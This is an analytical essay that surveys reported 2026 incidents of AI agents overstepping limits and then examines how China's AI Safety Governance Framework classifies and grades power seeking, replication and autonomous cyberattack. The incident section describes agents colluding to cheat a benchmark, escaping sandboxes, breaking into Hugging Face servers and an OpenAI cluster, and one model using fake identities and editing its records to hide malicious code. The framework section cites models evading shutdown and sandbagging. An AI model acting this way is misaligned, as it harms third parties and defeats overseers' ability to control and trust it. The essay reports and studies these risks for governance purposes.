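OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. The agents had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. Each was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

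Instead, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to exchange messages and get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. The message exchange behind the attack began on 8 July, but OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed earlier signs in late May.

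Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

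The agents' motive was rather mundane, since in both OpenAI's and METR's accounts they were trying to cheat on a test. Many agents with impossible tasks had already worked out the correct flags by cheating. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained a flag and hoped data at Hugging Face would help them fool it. OpenAI had not built that check into its version of the test, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score. OpenAI puts more emphasis than METR on agents looking for ready-made solutions.

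Some of the behaviour is harder to explain as cheating on an assigned task. OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access, login credentials and information that might be useful to the group. METR found that some agents volunteered for experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. This resembles what the instrumental convergence argument predicts, since access and information were useful to all the agents whatever their tasks. However, the group was still trying to pass the test, and a few agents refused to join in once they recognised what the others were doing.

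The incident bears on Thorstad's objection that a theorem about arbitrary goals reveals little about a trained agent. These were trained agents, and over 90 per cent of those active when the attack began soon took part. But OpenAI traced the behaviour to particular features of the training. One training run reinforced attempts to look for hidden files and test the system's limits, and these became more common as the run went on. Unauthorised messages between agents also increased. In a later experiment, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. So the incident supports the claim that AI agents can learn to gather unauthorised access, but gives much less support to the claim that they do so by default.

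The outside investigation had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, could not run the main model themselves, and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, although they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report identifies. The investigation did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

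AISI had a smaller incident of its own in the same month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, in which it tested seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

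Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by Mythos 5, so there were fewer than 19 separate incidents. The agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI found no resulting harm but warned that harm had sometimes been only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being careful.

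AISI had made the behaviour more likely by deliberately allowing internet access, switching off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and not instructing the agent to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. In others, it had the instructions it needed and went beyond the task anyway. When the report came out, AISI could not say how far the agent had understood that it was dealing with real people.

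Anthropic investigated the same question after an incident in its own testing. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 and an internal research model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In September Anthropic edited the record of an incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and had Mythos 5 continue from there. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still attacked, so mistaking reality for an exercise cannot fully explain its behaviour.

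Anthropic still considered these incidents narrow. The models pursued only the exercises, sometimes tried to stop, did not work with other agents and did not hide evidence. These findings apply only to the cases Anthropic examined. In the AISI incident, the same model did try to hide what it had done.

A milder case followed in August, when Frontier Security, an American start-up, was testing Kimi K3. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reported that the model reached the open internet and copied the answer to its task. The model did not attack anyone. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes a dispute over whether the model or the testers' configuration of the environment was at fault. Under either explanation, the case is weak evidence of power seeking, because the model gained only the answer to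 one problem.

In October Anthropic disclosed more cases, this time from internal use as well as evaluations. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. According to Fortune, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A false tip gives a model no useful power, but it does show that small models can overstep too, with consequences for people who have nothing to do with the test.

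METR has counted 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents did something their users did not want, escaped from a test or fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software projects in simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. Schwab and colleagues cite the July incidents in asking whether the law should set separate duties for general-purpose models, since every product built on a model inherits its abilities.

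If power seeking means taking access that operators have not allowed, the evidence for it is now strong. Models from several developers have done it, the developers have published embarrassing accounts of it, and outsiders have examined the largest case. Scientific American points out that agents can cause damage without an agenda of their own.

There is still no good evidence that AI systems have a standing drive for power, one that would lead them to accumulate access even when no task called for it. An evaluator could test for this by giving a model an easy task with a clear end, leaving valuable access within reach, and checking whether the model took any of it after finishing. The closest evidence so far is the OpenAI agents that carried on after finding the right flag, but they thought they had not yet met the test's requirements.

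No model survived outside its developer's control in these incidents either. Some of the agents' work outlasted individual runs. At AISI, later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one left behind, and at OpenAI, agents set up a new message exchange after engineers unknowingly wiped the old one. But the agents depended on computing that other people controlled. METR found that activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply after a large share of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and AISI shut down all its runs within an hour of its security alert.

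## China's AI Safety Governance Framework: categories and grading

China's AI Safety Governance Framework is a catalogue of AI risks with advice on handling them. A Chinese standards committee first published it in 2024 and has revised it every September since. In the 2024 version, the committee treated an AI system that gathers resources for itself as a future danger. In the September 2026 version, it listed AI models that break out of tests and hack real systems among current risks.

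Replication, power seeking and cyberattack belong to different parts of the catalogue, and some of them have moved between versions. These moves matter because a risk's place in the catalogue affects who should deal with it.

### Who writes the framework

China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) writes the framework. Although TC260 belongs to the national standards administration, it works on the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* came out on 9 September 2024, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026.

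For version 3.0, TC260 brought in research institutes, companies and two specialist bodies, which Xinhua names as the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) similarly describes the 2025 version as a government draft written with professional institutions, research organisations and leading enterprises. The companies that helped draft the advice will also be among those expected to follow it, which probably makes it more practical but also gives them a chance to soften it.

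The framework is non-binding guidance. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company's conduct, in an interview with the state broadcaster (CCTV News, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Wen also expects companies that follow it voluntarily to earn more trust from customers. Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework*, files version 2.0 under "Cybersecurity regulation", which a foreign reader could easily take to mean binding rules.

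### Inherent, application and derivative risks

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides risks into three classes according to where they come from:

- **Inherent risks** come from flaws in the technology itself: the model, its algorithms, its data, and the hardware and software it runs on.
- **Application risks** arise when people put AI to use and someone uses it wrongly, carelessly or maliciously.
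- **Derivative risks** are effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. They include the possibility that AI escapes human control.

Suppose a hospital buys an AI system to handle its appointments. If the system invents an appointment, that is an inherent risk. If a thief tricks it into handing over patient records, that is mostly an application risk, although a weakness in the model may have helped. If hospitals everywhere lay off their receptionists, that is a derivative risk.

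The framework groups its technical countermeasures by the same three classes, so a risk's class suggests who should act. If a hospital uses a model to handle appointments, only the developer can retrain the model to stop it inventing them, but the hospital can decide which records the system may open. Neither can do much about receptionists' jobs across the country, which are a matter for government. Version 3.0 also separates the duties of model developers, service providers and users, and has guidelines for developing, deploying, running and using a model.

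Wen explained that version 1.0 of the framework concentrated on inherent and application risks, and that version 2.0 added derivative risks as a third class. The three dangerous categories moved between the two versions as follows.

| Category | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) | Who is best placed to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication | Future scenario, among the ethical risks of applications | Future scenario, among derivative risks | Absent from the list of present model behaviour; escape from human control is a derivative risk | Governments and developers |
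| Power seeking | Part of the same scenario | Part of the same scenario | Inherent risk: models taking permissions and resources without authorisation | Model developers |
| Autonomous cyberattack | Application risk: people attacking with AI | Application risk: people attacking with AI | Application risk: also agents attacking unasked | Companies that deploy agents and set their permissions |

### From future scenario to present fault

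Version 1.0 put replication and power seeking into a single scenario, in which AI might one day acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek external power and try to take control from humans. AI Safety in China described the framework at the time as giving "substantial treatment" to the risks of frontier AI, but the framework covered this scenario only briefly. TC260 listed it under ethics, alongside discrimination and disruption of the social order, and gave companies little basis for testing.

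The scenario also made self-awareness part of the danger. This makes the scenario harder to use, because regulators have no agreed test for self-awareness. The argument doesn't require self-awareness either, since the website assistant in the earlier example could pose the danger with only a company card and a reason to keep running.

Version 2.0 kept the scenario, moved it to the new derivative class, and added the possibility of a sudden and unexpected leap in AI's intelligence. Such a leap could leave people with less warning. If abilities grow gradually, evaluators can see a model get better at copying itself from one release to the next, as AISI did with RepliBench, but after a sudden leap they might learn very little about the current model from the last test result.

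The 2025 version of the framework also added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory quoted in China Daily, called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance and said the aim had grown from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) says the framework recognises two routes to catastrophe: malicious users could gain dangerous knowledge, or an AI system could evade its creators, acquire resources and replicate.

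The main change in the year after version 1.0 was in the technology. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares version 1.0 to a declaration of goals and principles. It attributes the revision to large models turning into agents, small open-source models that more people could run, and progress on brain-computer interfaces. Agents matter most for the three categories, since a system that only answers questions has few opportunities to acquire anything.

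Version 3.0 now treats power seeking as a fault of current models. Section 2.1.1, which covers risks in the model itself and starts with false or invented output, now has an entry on behaviour that departs from expectations. The entry says that a model trying to complete a task may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around security measures. It may also deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

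This description is much more usable than the one in version 1.0. A model doesn't need to be self-aware or want power for its own sake to fit it, because the description attributes the behaviour to the task the model is trying to finish. That is close to step 1 of the argument for instrumental convergence, and to what investigators found in the OpenAI incident. The test is also clearer than the Beijing scientists' red line on "unduly" gaining power, because an investigator can compare the permissions a model used with those it had received. Like any rule about authorisation, though, it forbids very little when the permissions are vague.

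The entry leaves out influence, so it would not easily cover Bollinger and colleagues' example of a properly deployed agent that slowly outgrows its role.

A box in the framework gives three kinds of evidence, all from industry reports. Some models have refused to stop when told to shut down, and changed or disabled the shutdown script to keep working. Others noticed that they were being evaluated and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Models have also exploited flaws or mistakes in a test environment to escape it and break into real outside systems to improve their scores. The box names no company, but the last description closely matches what OpenAI's agents did in July, two months before version 3.0 appeared.

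The box shows that the behaviour has occurred, but not how common it is, since it refers to individual models. The framework concludes that such behaviour makes a system harder to control and interrupt, and makes its safety test results harder to trust. This seems right, but less trustworthy test results are a problem for the framework itself, which relies on testing in many places.

This list of present behaviour does not include replication, which fits the laboratory evidence that models have copied themselves only after someone told them to. Escape from human control remains in the derivative class, where version 2.0 had put the self-replication scenario. The new preface does move one part of that scenario into the present. In 2025 the drafters worried about a sudden leap, but a year later they describe an acceleration under way. The preface says AI already shows signs of recursively improving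 itself, and it calls for vigilance in case the speed and direction of progress exceed what people can predict and control.

Replication may still need attention now, despite its place in the catalogue. Palisade Research's agents needed only to be told to copy a model, and a criminal could give the same instruction. A developer that reads only the section on model risks might conclude that testing for power seeking is urgent and testing for copying is not. The same test could cover both if the evaluator also checked whether the model had copied itself to another machine.

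Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition in Chinese writing of *shikong*, the Chinese word for loss of control, as applied to AI. The glossary distinguishes between a system no longer following set rules or human wishes and people losing the ability to operate and manage it. In the first case, someone may still be able to shut the system down.

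Version 3.0 uses *shikong* ("loss of control") for events of very different severity. One passage describes a warehouse robot going out of control and disrupting the other robots. The principle on loss of control covers both the behaviour of agents and keeping AI under human control at all times. On Stix and colleagues' scale, the warehouse incident would usually be a deviation, while permanent loss of human control would be at the other end. A Chinese official who warns of *shikong* could mean either, and translators tend to use "loss of control" for both.

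### Cyberattacks with and without an attacker

Version 1.0 treated cyberattacks as something people do with AI. Attackers could use AI to find software flaws, guess passwords or write malicious code, making attacks easier and faster. Version 3.0 has a separate section on the disruption of cybersecurity (2.2.3), with three entries.

The spread of attack ability is the entry closest to the old concern. A person can now describe an attack in ordinary language and have AI carry out complicated operations, or even build and distribute autonomous weapons. The next entry is the weakness of defences. Many security products look for known patterns, such as the code of a previously seen virus, and may fail against an attack that changes its methods as it goes. The AI Safety Governance Framework adds that uneven progress in AI could upset the balance of cyber capabilities.

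The remaining entry concerns an agent that oversteps the rules while pursuing a legitimate task, forms an intention to attack on its own and carries out the attack. According to the AI Safety Governance Framework, this could in serious cases cause widespread incidents with no warning.

TC260's entry on autonomous attack is therefore narrower than the definition used here, which also includes attacks that a person orders and an AI system performs. The dental practice break-in would come under the spread of attack ability because a criminal chose the target, and so would the campaign that hackers ran with Claude Code. OpenAI's agents fit the entry on autonomous attack. The distinction is useful for assigning blame, because police can look for the person who ordered an attack, but if nobody ordered it, investigators need the instructions, permissions and logs.

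The word "intention" is less helpful. An investigator can't observe an intention, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal it. It would be enough to ask whether anyone had ordered or authorised the attack, since the harm to the victim is the same whether or not the model intended it. Unlike the Beijing red line, the entry also sets no minimum level of damage. A warning doesn't need one, but a ban or a duty to report based on the entry probably would.

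A second box describes how a model's faulty reasoning turns into a real attack. This happens when the agent has permission to use the network, run programs and handle files, but the limits on the model's behaviour, the isolation of its working environment and live monitoring are too weak. The box also mentions tests in which advanced models completed simulated multi-step attacks, broke out of the test environment and connected to outside networks.

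Classing these attacks as application risks is slightly odd, because those risks are supposed to come from people misusing AI, and here the user has asked for something legitimate. The classification makes sense if the aim is to reach the company that deploys the agent, because that company decides what the agent may access. A bank that asks an agent to test its login page, for example, can't do much about the model's tendency to look for other ways in, but it can confine the agent to an isolated copy of the page.

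That tendency belongs to the model, and version 3.0 also lists it in the box on model risks, which includes escaping from a test to break into a real system. The box on cyberattacks includes a similar event. Developers and deployers therefore both have a reason to act, but each can also blame the other. Responsibility was hardly in question in July, since OpenAI had trained the model and was running the test. It would quickly come into question if a hospital deployed a Chinese open-weight model through a contractor and the model attacked a supplier.

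### How the grading works

Classification tells a company what kind of risk it has. Grading tells it how much effort the risk deserves. Version 1.0 already called for grading AI systems, and version 2.0 introduced principles for doing it, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports. SESEC is a European project that follows Chinese standards. The method in version 3.0, which has an appendix on grading, works roughly like this:

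1. **Identify the risks.** Go through the inherent, application and derivative risks of the system.
2. **Look at the application scenario.** A mistake in a hospital can do more harm than a mistake in a video game.
3. **Look at the level of intelligence.** A system that plans and carries out a long task by itself leaves people fewer chances to catch an error than one that suggests the next word.
4. **Look at the scale of use.** A fault that reaches ten million people is worse than the same fault in one office.
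5. **Match the measures to the grade.** A higher grade calls for stronger precautions, and the grade should change as the system and its use change.

The drafters present scenario, intelligence and scale as the main dimensions but allow for others. In a longer text of the same interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen described the last step as a dynamic balance. Safety requirements for a new product go up if it turns out to be riskier and come down if it turns out to be safer.

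An AI agent that maintains the computer network of a group of six hospitals, for example, should get a fairly high grade. It installs updates, restarts servers and closes unused accounts. The scenario raises its grade because a wrong restart could interrupt surgery. Its level of intelligence also raises the grade, because it plans its own work and acts on live systems. Its scale is modest, since six hospitals are a small part of a national health service.

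The hospitals would then have good reason to bring in outside testers, keep a person in charge of restarts and rehearse switching the agent off. If a bakery used the same model to write its menus, the grade would be much lower, and most of those precautions would not be worth the money. If the agent spread to every hospital in the country, its scale would rate as high as the other two dimensions.

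Grading systems by their use works well for most of the framework's risks, where harm depends on that use, but less well for autonomous replication, power seeking and cyberattack. A hospital agent and a bakery's menu writer could run on the same model, with the same ability to break into a network. If the bakery's version has internet access and can run programs, its low grade could understate the risk.

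The OpenAI incident is harder to grade with this method. The main model was taking a test and had no customers, so two of the three dimensions would have lowered its grade, and only its level of intelligence would have raised it. The grade therefore depends largely on how the ratings are combined. If it is something like an average, such a model could look fairly safe. If the worst rating decides, the model gets a high grade, but so does every capable model, including the one at the bakery.

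A better approach for these categories would be to grade the model before anyone decides how to use it, and then grade each use. The developer would test whether the model can copy itself or carry out an attack, and the result would set a minimum grade for every product built on the model. The bakery could lower that minimum for its menu writer by removing its internet access and permission to run programs, neither of which it needs. Grading by "level of intelligence" could develop this way if graders took it to mean particular abilities and tested for them.

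TC260's approach takes more account of circumstances than a training compute threshold does, but it is harder to apply consistently because two careful people could disagree about how intelligent an agent is. The grading could more easily serve as a basis for advice than for fines.

### The countermeasures

Some of the most demanding proposals date from version 1.0, in which TC260 proposed registering AI systems if their computing and reasoning capacity passed a threshold or if they were used in particular sectors. It also wanted systems in government, critical infrastructure and areas affecting public safety to have effective emergency controls. The Beijing scientists had asked for similar registration six months earlier, although TC260 set no number for the threshold. An emergency stop does little against copies on other people's machines, so operators have good reason to check an agent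 for attempts at replication before deploying it.

Version 3.0 combines technical and management measures. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), officials and industry representatives said companies should build safety into every stage of a product, from design to withdrawal, and have procedures for detecting, locating and handling problems. They said the government should improve rules, standards and monitoring. Industry bodies can collect cases and share news of incidents, which would help small companies learn from attacks on larger ones.

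Testing has three layers. A company assesses itself, an outside organisation verifies the result, and regulators review it or make spot checks. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0, told CCTV that testers should keep changing the test content and scenarios as the technology develops. Varying the tests matters especially for power seeking, because a model may recognise a familiar test.

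Outside testing is more valuable than the company's own. A developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to accept results that show no danger, and this is easier when the model hides its abilities. An independent tester has less to lose from a bad result, but it needs enough time and access to the model.

China still lacks some of these tests. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology centre, which helped to draft the framework, told CCTV that there was not yet routine professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components or the strength of a model's guardrails. Guardrail strength is especially relevant to cyberattack, because weak guardrails let a criminal direct an agent to attack a target.

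Open-weight models are a particular difficulty for China because many of its leading developers publish their weights. Version 3.0 notes that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that the developer can't fix every copy at once. It also criticises closed models because their makers set the safety rules alone and outsiders can't easily check them. According to the interviewer in the 华侨网 text, the framework now prohibits certain conduct in downloading and using open models. This can help careful companies see what to avoid, but it won't restrain a hacker who already has the weights.

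The AI Safety Governance Framework also proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which developers can try out new products under a regulator's supervision and make mistakes without the usual consequences. These differ from technical sandboxes, which isolate an agent from other computers. A company in a regulatory sandbox could still accidentally leave its agent connected to the internet.

The framework has a nine-page appendix on risk management for agents, three times as long as its appendix on grading. By contrast, the technical countermeasures for derivative risks take up about one page of the Chinese text, compared with three for application risks. Length is a crude measure, but the difference is understandable. Companies know how to restrict an agent's permissions, but nobody has a reliable technical answer to AI that has escaped human control. Most of the useful work on replication therefore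 has to happen earlier, while the developer still controls the system.

In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that in the organisation's own tests, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, Concordia's risk indices rose severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. These measurements come from one organisation, but they fit the change in TC260's priorities.

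### Domestic roadmap or diplomacy

Observers disagree about whether the framework is mainly a plan for Chinese regulators and companies or a message to other governments. The new entries on power seeking and cyberattack could become required tests for Chinese developers if it is mainly a domestic plan, but may have little effect on how anyone builds a model if it is mainly a message abroad.

Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read the framework as written for a domestic audience. They call version 2.0 a standards roadmap and TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. They argue that the document shows how the country's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risk, including a growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. The framework's contents support this reading, since its entries on careless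 data labelling, faults in computing libraries and plugins that hijack an agent are useful to engineers rather than diplomats. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, also lists the first version as applying mainly to the private sector in its entry *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*.

The framework also has diplomatic aims. TC260 presents it as a way of carrying out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and the 2026 edition includes a full English version. Its principles promote the World AI Cooperation Organisation as a platform for international rules. Its list of risks to AI infrastructure includes unnamed countries using technological monopolies and export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. These restrictions are a real problem for Chinese developers, but listing them is also a criticism of the United States.

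The timing of version 3.0 is weaker evidence for the diplomatic view than it seems. The framework appeared less than two weeks before President Xi Jinping met President Trump in Washington, with AI governance expected to be on the agenda, as PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported. Concordia AI asked in its newsletter what the framework revealed before the meeting. But TC260 has published every version in mid-September, around China's annual cybersecurity week, and would probably have published this one then without a summit.

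The wording is better evidence. In July 2026, Xi told the World AI Conference that countries should build up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and keep AI under human control. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American research institute that hopes for such cooperation, quotes the speech. The principle on loss of control in version 3.0 repeats the list almost item for item, so the drafters were evidently following Xi's language. This gives the principle political weight in China but makes it a poor guide to what TC260's engineers would have written by themselves. The entry on models that take unauthorised permissions has no counterpart in the speech, so it is a better guide to the engineers' own concerns.

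China's government has been less receptive when Americans raise similar fears. On the day version 3.0 came out, its foreign ministry rebuked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for an essay on AI safety that described a race between democratic and authoritarian states. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) attributes the rebuke to Beijing's wish for an equal say in setting international standards. On this reading, Chinese officials can take loss of control seriously and still reject a plan that would leave them behind. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) recounts that the summit produced a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither side agreed to slow down. A shared description of dangerous incidents would at least help officials decide when to use the channel.

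Opinion inside China is also more divided than a single official document suggests. AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control from very advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the risk unlikely in the near term. In May 2026, a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* judged that the subject had risen much higher on the government's agenda but that the government was still undecided about it. Version 3.0, released four months later, went further than its predecessors on agents but still describes promoting innovation as the first priority.

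The two views are compatible, and each probably explains different parts of the document. The entries on unauthorised permissions and on agents that attack without being told to are specific enough for a Chinese company to use, and the incidents behind them could happen with its own models. The broader language about human survival and global consensus requires little of any particular company and is easier to explain as diplomacy. The best test of the domestic view is whether TC260 and the regulators turn the specific entries into standards that developers must meet.

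## How China's framework becomes standards, rules and law

Chinese regulators cannot fine a company for ignoring the AI Safety Governance Framework, because it is guidance, and under the Administrative Penalty Law only laws, regulations and formal government rules can create penalties. But TC260 can turn the framework's categories into technical standards, which regulators then use to judge whether a company has met an existing legal duty, and lawmakers and ministries can write the categories into binding rules. Labelling AI-generated content began as a standard and is now a legal duty. Power seeking and autonomous cyberattack have reached roughly the stage of guidance for AI agents, and autonomous replication hardly appears outside the framework.

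### From framework to standard

In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 of the framework, TC260 released a draft plan called the "AI Safety Standards System (V1.0)". According to Sheehan and Singer, it mapped the current and future technical standards that companies and regulators would need to put the framework into practice. The plan created no duties, but it gave companies an idea of what to prepare for.

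Some of the labelling standards were final and in effect within nine months, helped by a legal duty to label that already existed. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) lists labelling among the requirements of China's 2023 rules on "deep synthesis", which cover AI-generated media such as face-swapped videos. A more detailed regulation on labels took effect in September 2025, together with a mandatory national standard on how to apply them.

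Compliance with the labelling rules is still patchy. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report from a state research institute for information technology, found a lot of unlabelled AI content on short-video platforms. Software that detects hidden marks is expensive and not very accurate, companies use incompatible marks, and a mark in a file's metadata often disappears when someone compresses or edits the file. The report came out in January 2026, four months after the rules took effect, so some of these problems may have been temporary. But labels are easier to check than a model's behaviour, because an inspector can look for a label in a video, while finding out whether a model takes permissions that nobody gave it requires a carefully built test.

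The grading standard is at a much earlier stage. Version 2.0 of the framework introduced five levels of risk, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Ten days after its release, in September 2025, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for classifying and grading risks. The committee issued the draft for comment on 15 July 2026, as Mok (2026), in *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*, records. China Briefing, a business advisory publication, describes a method that works roughly as follows:

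1. **Classify the application** by the setting in which people use it, the task it performs (such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously), and its capability and autonomy.
2. **Assess the risks** by how likely they are and how much harm they would do.
3. **Assign one of five levels**, with the strictest applicable rating deciding the overall level.

For example, an agent that controls the pumps at a waterworks might pose mostly minor risks but also one major risk, that it could cut off a city's water. Its grade would be based on the major risk, even if its average risk were low.

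The draft applies to developers and operators of AI applications, so it does not cover models that are not yet part of an application, such as the main model in the OpenAI incident. A Chinese laboratory with a similar model might have nothing to grade until it started building a product.

The draft's appendix sorts risks into five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative effects, and ethics. An autonomous cyberattack fits easily under cyber systems, but power seeking and replication have no domain of their own. TC260 issued the draft two months before version 3.0 of the framework listed power seeking as a present fault, and the committee could add power seeking before it finishes the standard.

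The deadline for comments is unclear. China Briefing gives it as 13 September 2027 and notes that the wait is unusually long, and Digital Policy Alert's *China* entry for the standard has the same date. A 60-day consultation would have ended on 13 September 2026, so the year may well be a mistake. TC260 can work faster than the 2027 date suggests. LexisNexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026) describes an April draft with a comment period of about nine days, and the committee's finished ethics guide followed in May.

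National standards of this type are usually recommended, so a company may choose another method. But according to China Briefing, regulators often use them to judge compliance with binding laws, and state-owned companies may require suppliers to follow them. A small firm that sells scheduling software to a state hospital could therefore lose the contract for not following a voluntary standard.

### The guidelines on AI agents

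On 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator (CAC), planning agency (the National Development and Reform Commission, or NDRC) and industry ministry issued guidelines for AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes an English translation.

The guidelines address power seeking through rules on authorisation, though they don't name it. They divide decisions into those that only the user may make, those that need the user's permission, and those the agent may make by itself. The user keeps the right to know what the agent decides and has the final say, and the agent must not go beyond what the user has authorised.

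Suppose a building company has an agent that handles its invoices. The agent might sort them by itself, ask before paying a new supplier, and leave any decision about a loan to the owner. If it found the password to a second bank account and used that account to pay a bill on time, it would have exceeded its authorisation even though the bill was genuine. This limit is close to the entry on unauthorised permissions in version 3.0 of the framework, which appeared four months later. Both have the same weakness, because an owner who clicks "allow all" has authorised nearly everything.

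Loss of control appears in a list of security risks that developers should guard against, alongside poisoned data, privacy leaks, tampering with algorithms and system vulnerabilities. Geopolitechs translates the phrase as "loss of operational control". The other items on the list are faults that engineers can look for and fix, so the regulators seem to have had malfunctioning products in mind. Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) translates the CAC's own explanation, in which an official attributes unauthorised actions and "behavioral loss-of-control" to agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions. Most events of this kind would be deviations on Stix and colleagues' scale.

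The guidelines treat cyberattack mainly as misuse, with wording about preventing people from using agents for automated attacks, fraud and other crimes. An agent that attacks a supplier's network without being told to would fall more naturally under the rules on authorisation and behavioural controls. The guidelines do not mention replication, but the registration platform they ask the government to explore could help against it. The platform would give agents digital identities and list their developers and capabilities. If banks and cloud companies dealt only with registered agents, it would be harder for an unauthorised copy to rent a server, unless it used the original's identity.

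The guidelines create no penalties by themselves. Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) describes them as high-level opinions, and much of the text consists of requests for officials and companies to study, explore or develop something. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, overstates their legal status when it says they "require" developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents.

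Two parts of the guidelines could lead to binding duties. In sensitive sectors, the CAC and the relevant ministries are to decide where companies may use agents, and to apply registration, testing and product recalls under existing laws and standards. The guidelines also support mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, media and public security. For office work and entertainment, companies would mostly assess themselves.

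Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider American fears of runaway agents overstated. They argue that such scenarios assume unlimited resources and permissions, while in practice people can cap an agent's computing power and credit, restrict its access and shut it down. The OpenAI incident partly supports this argument. Ending many of the agents' runs did curb the attack, but some agents had already gained administrator access, and a limit is much less effective once an agent controls the system that enforces it.

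### What binding law covers

China's main binding rules on AI come from the CAC and concern what AI systems publish. Levy and Perl identify three:

- **Algorithmic recommendation (2022):** companies must register certain algorithms with the CAC and must not use them to manipulate opinion.
- **Deep synthesis (2023):** companies must verify users' real names and label AI-generated content.
- **Generative AI services (2023):** services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and respect "core socialist values".

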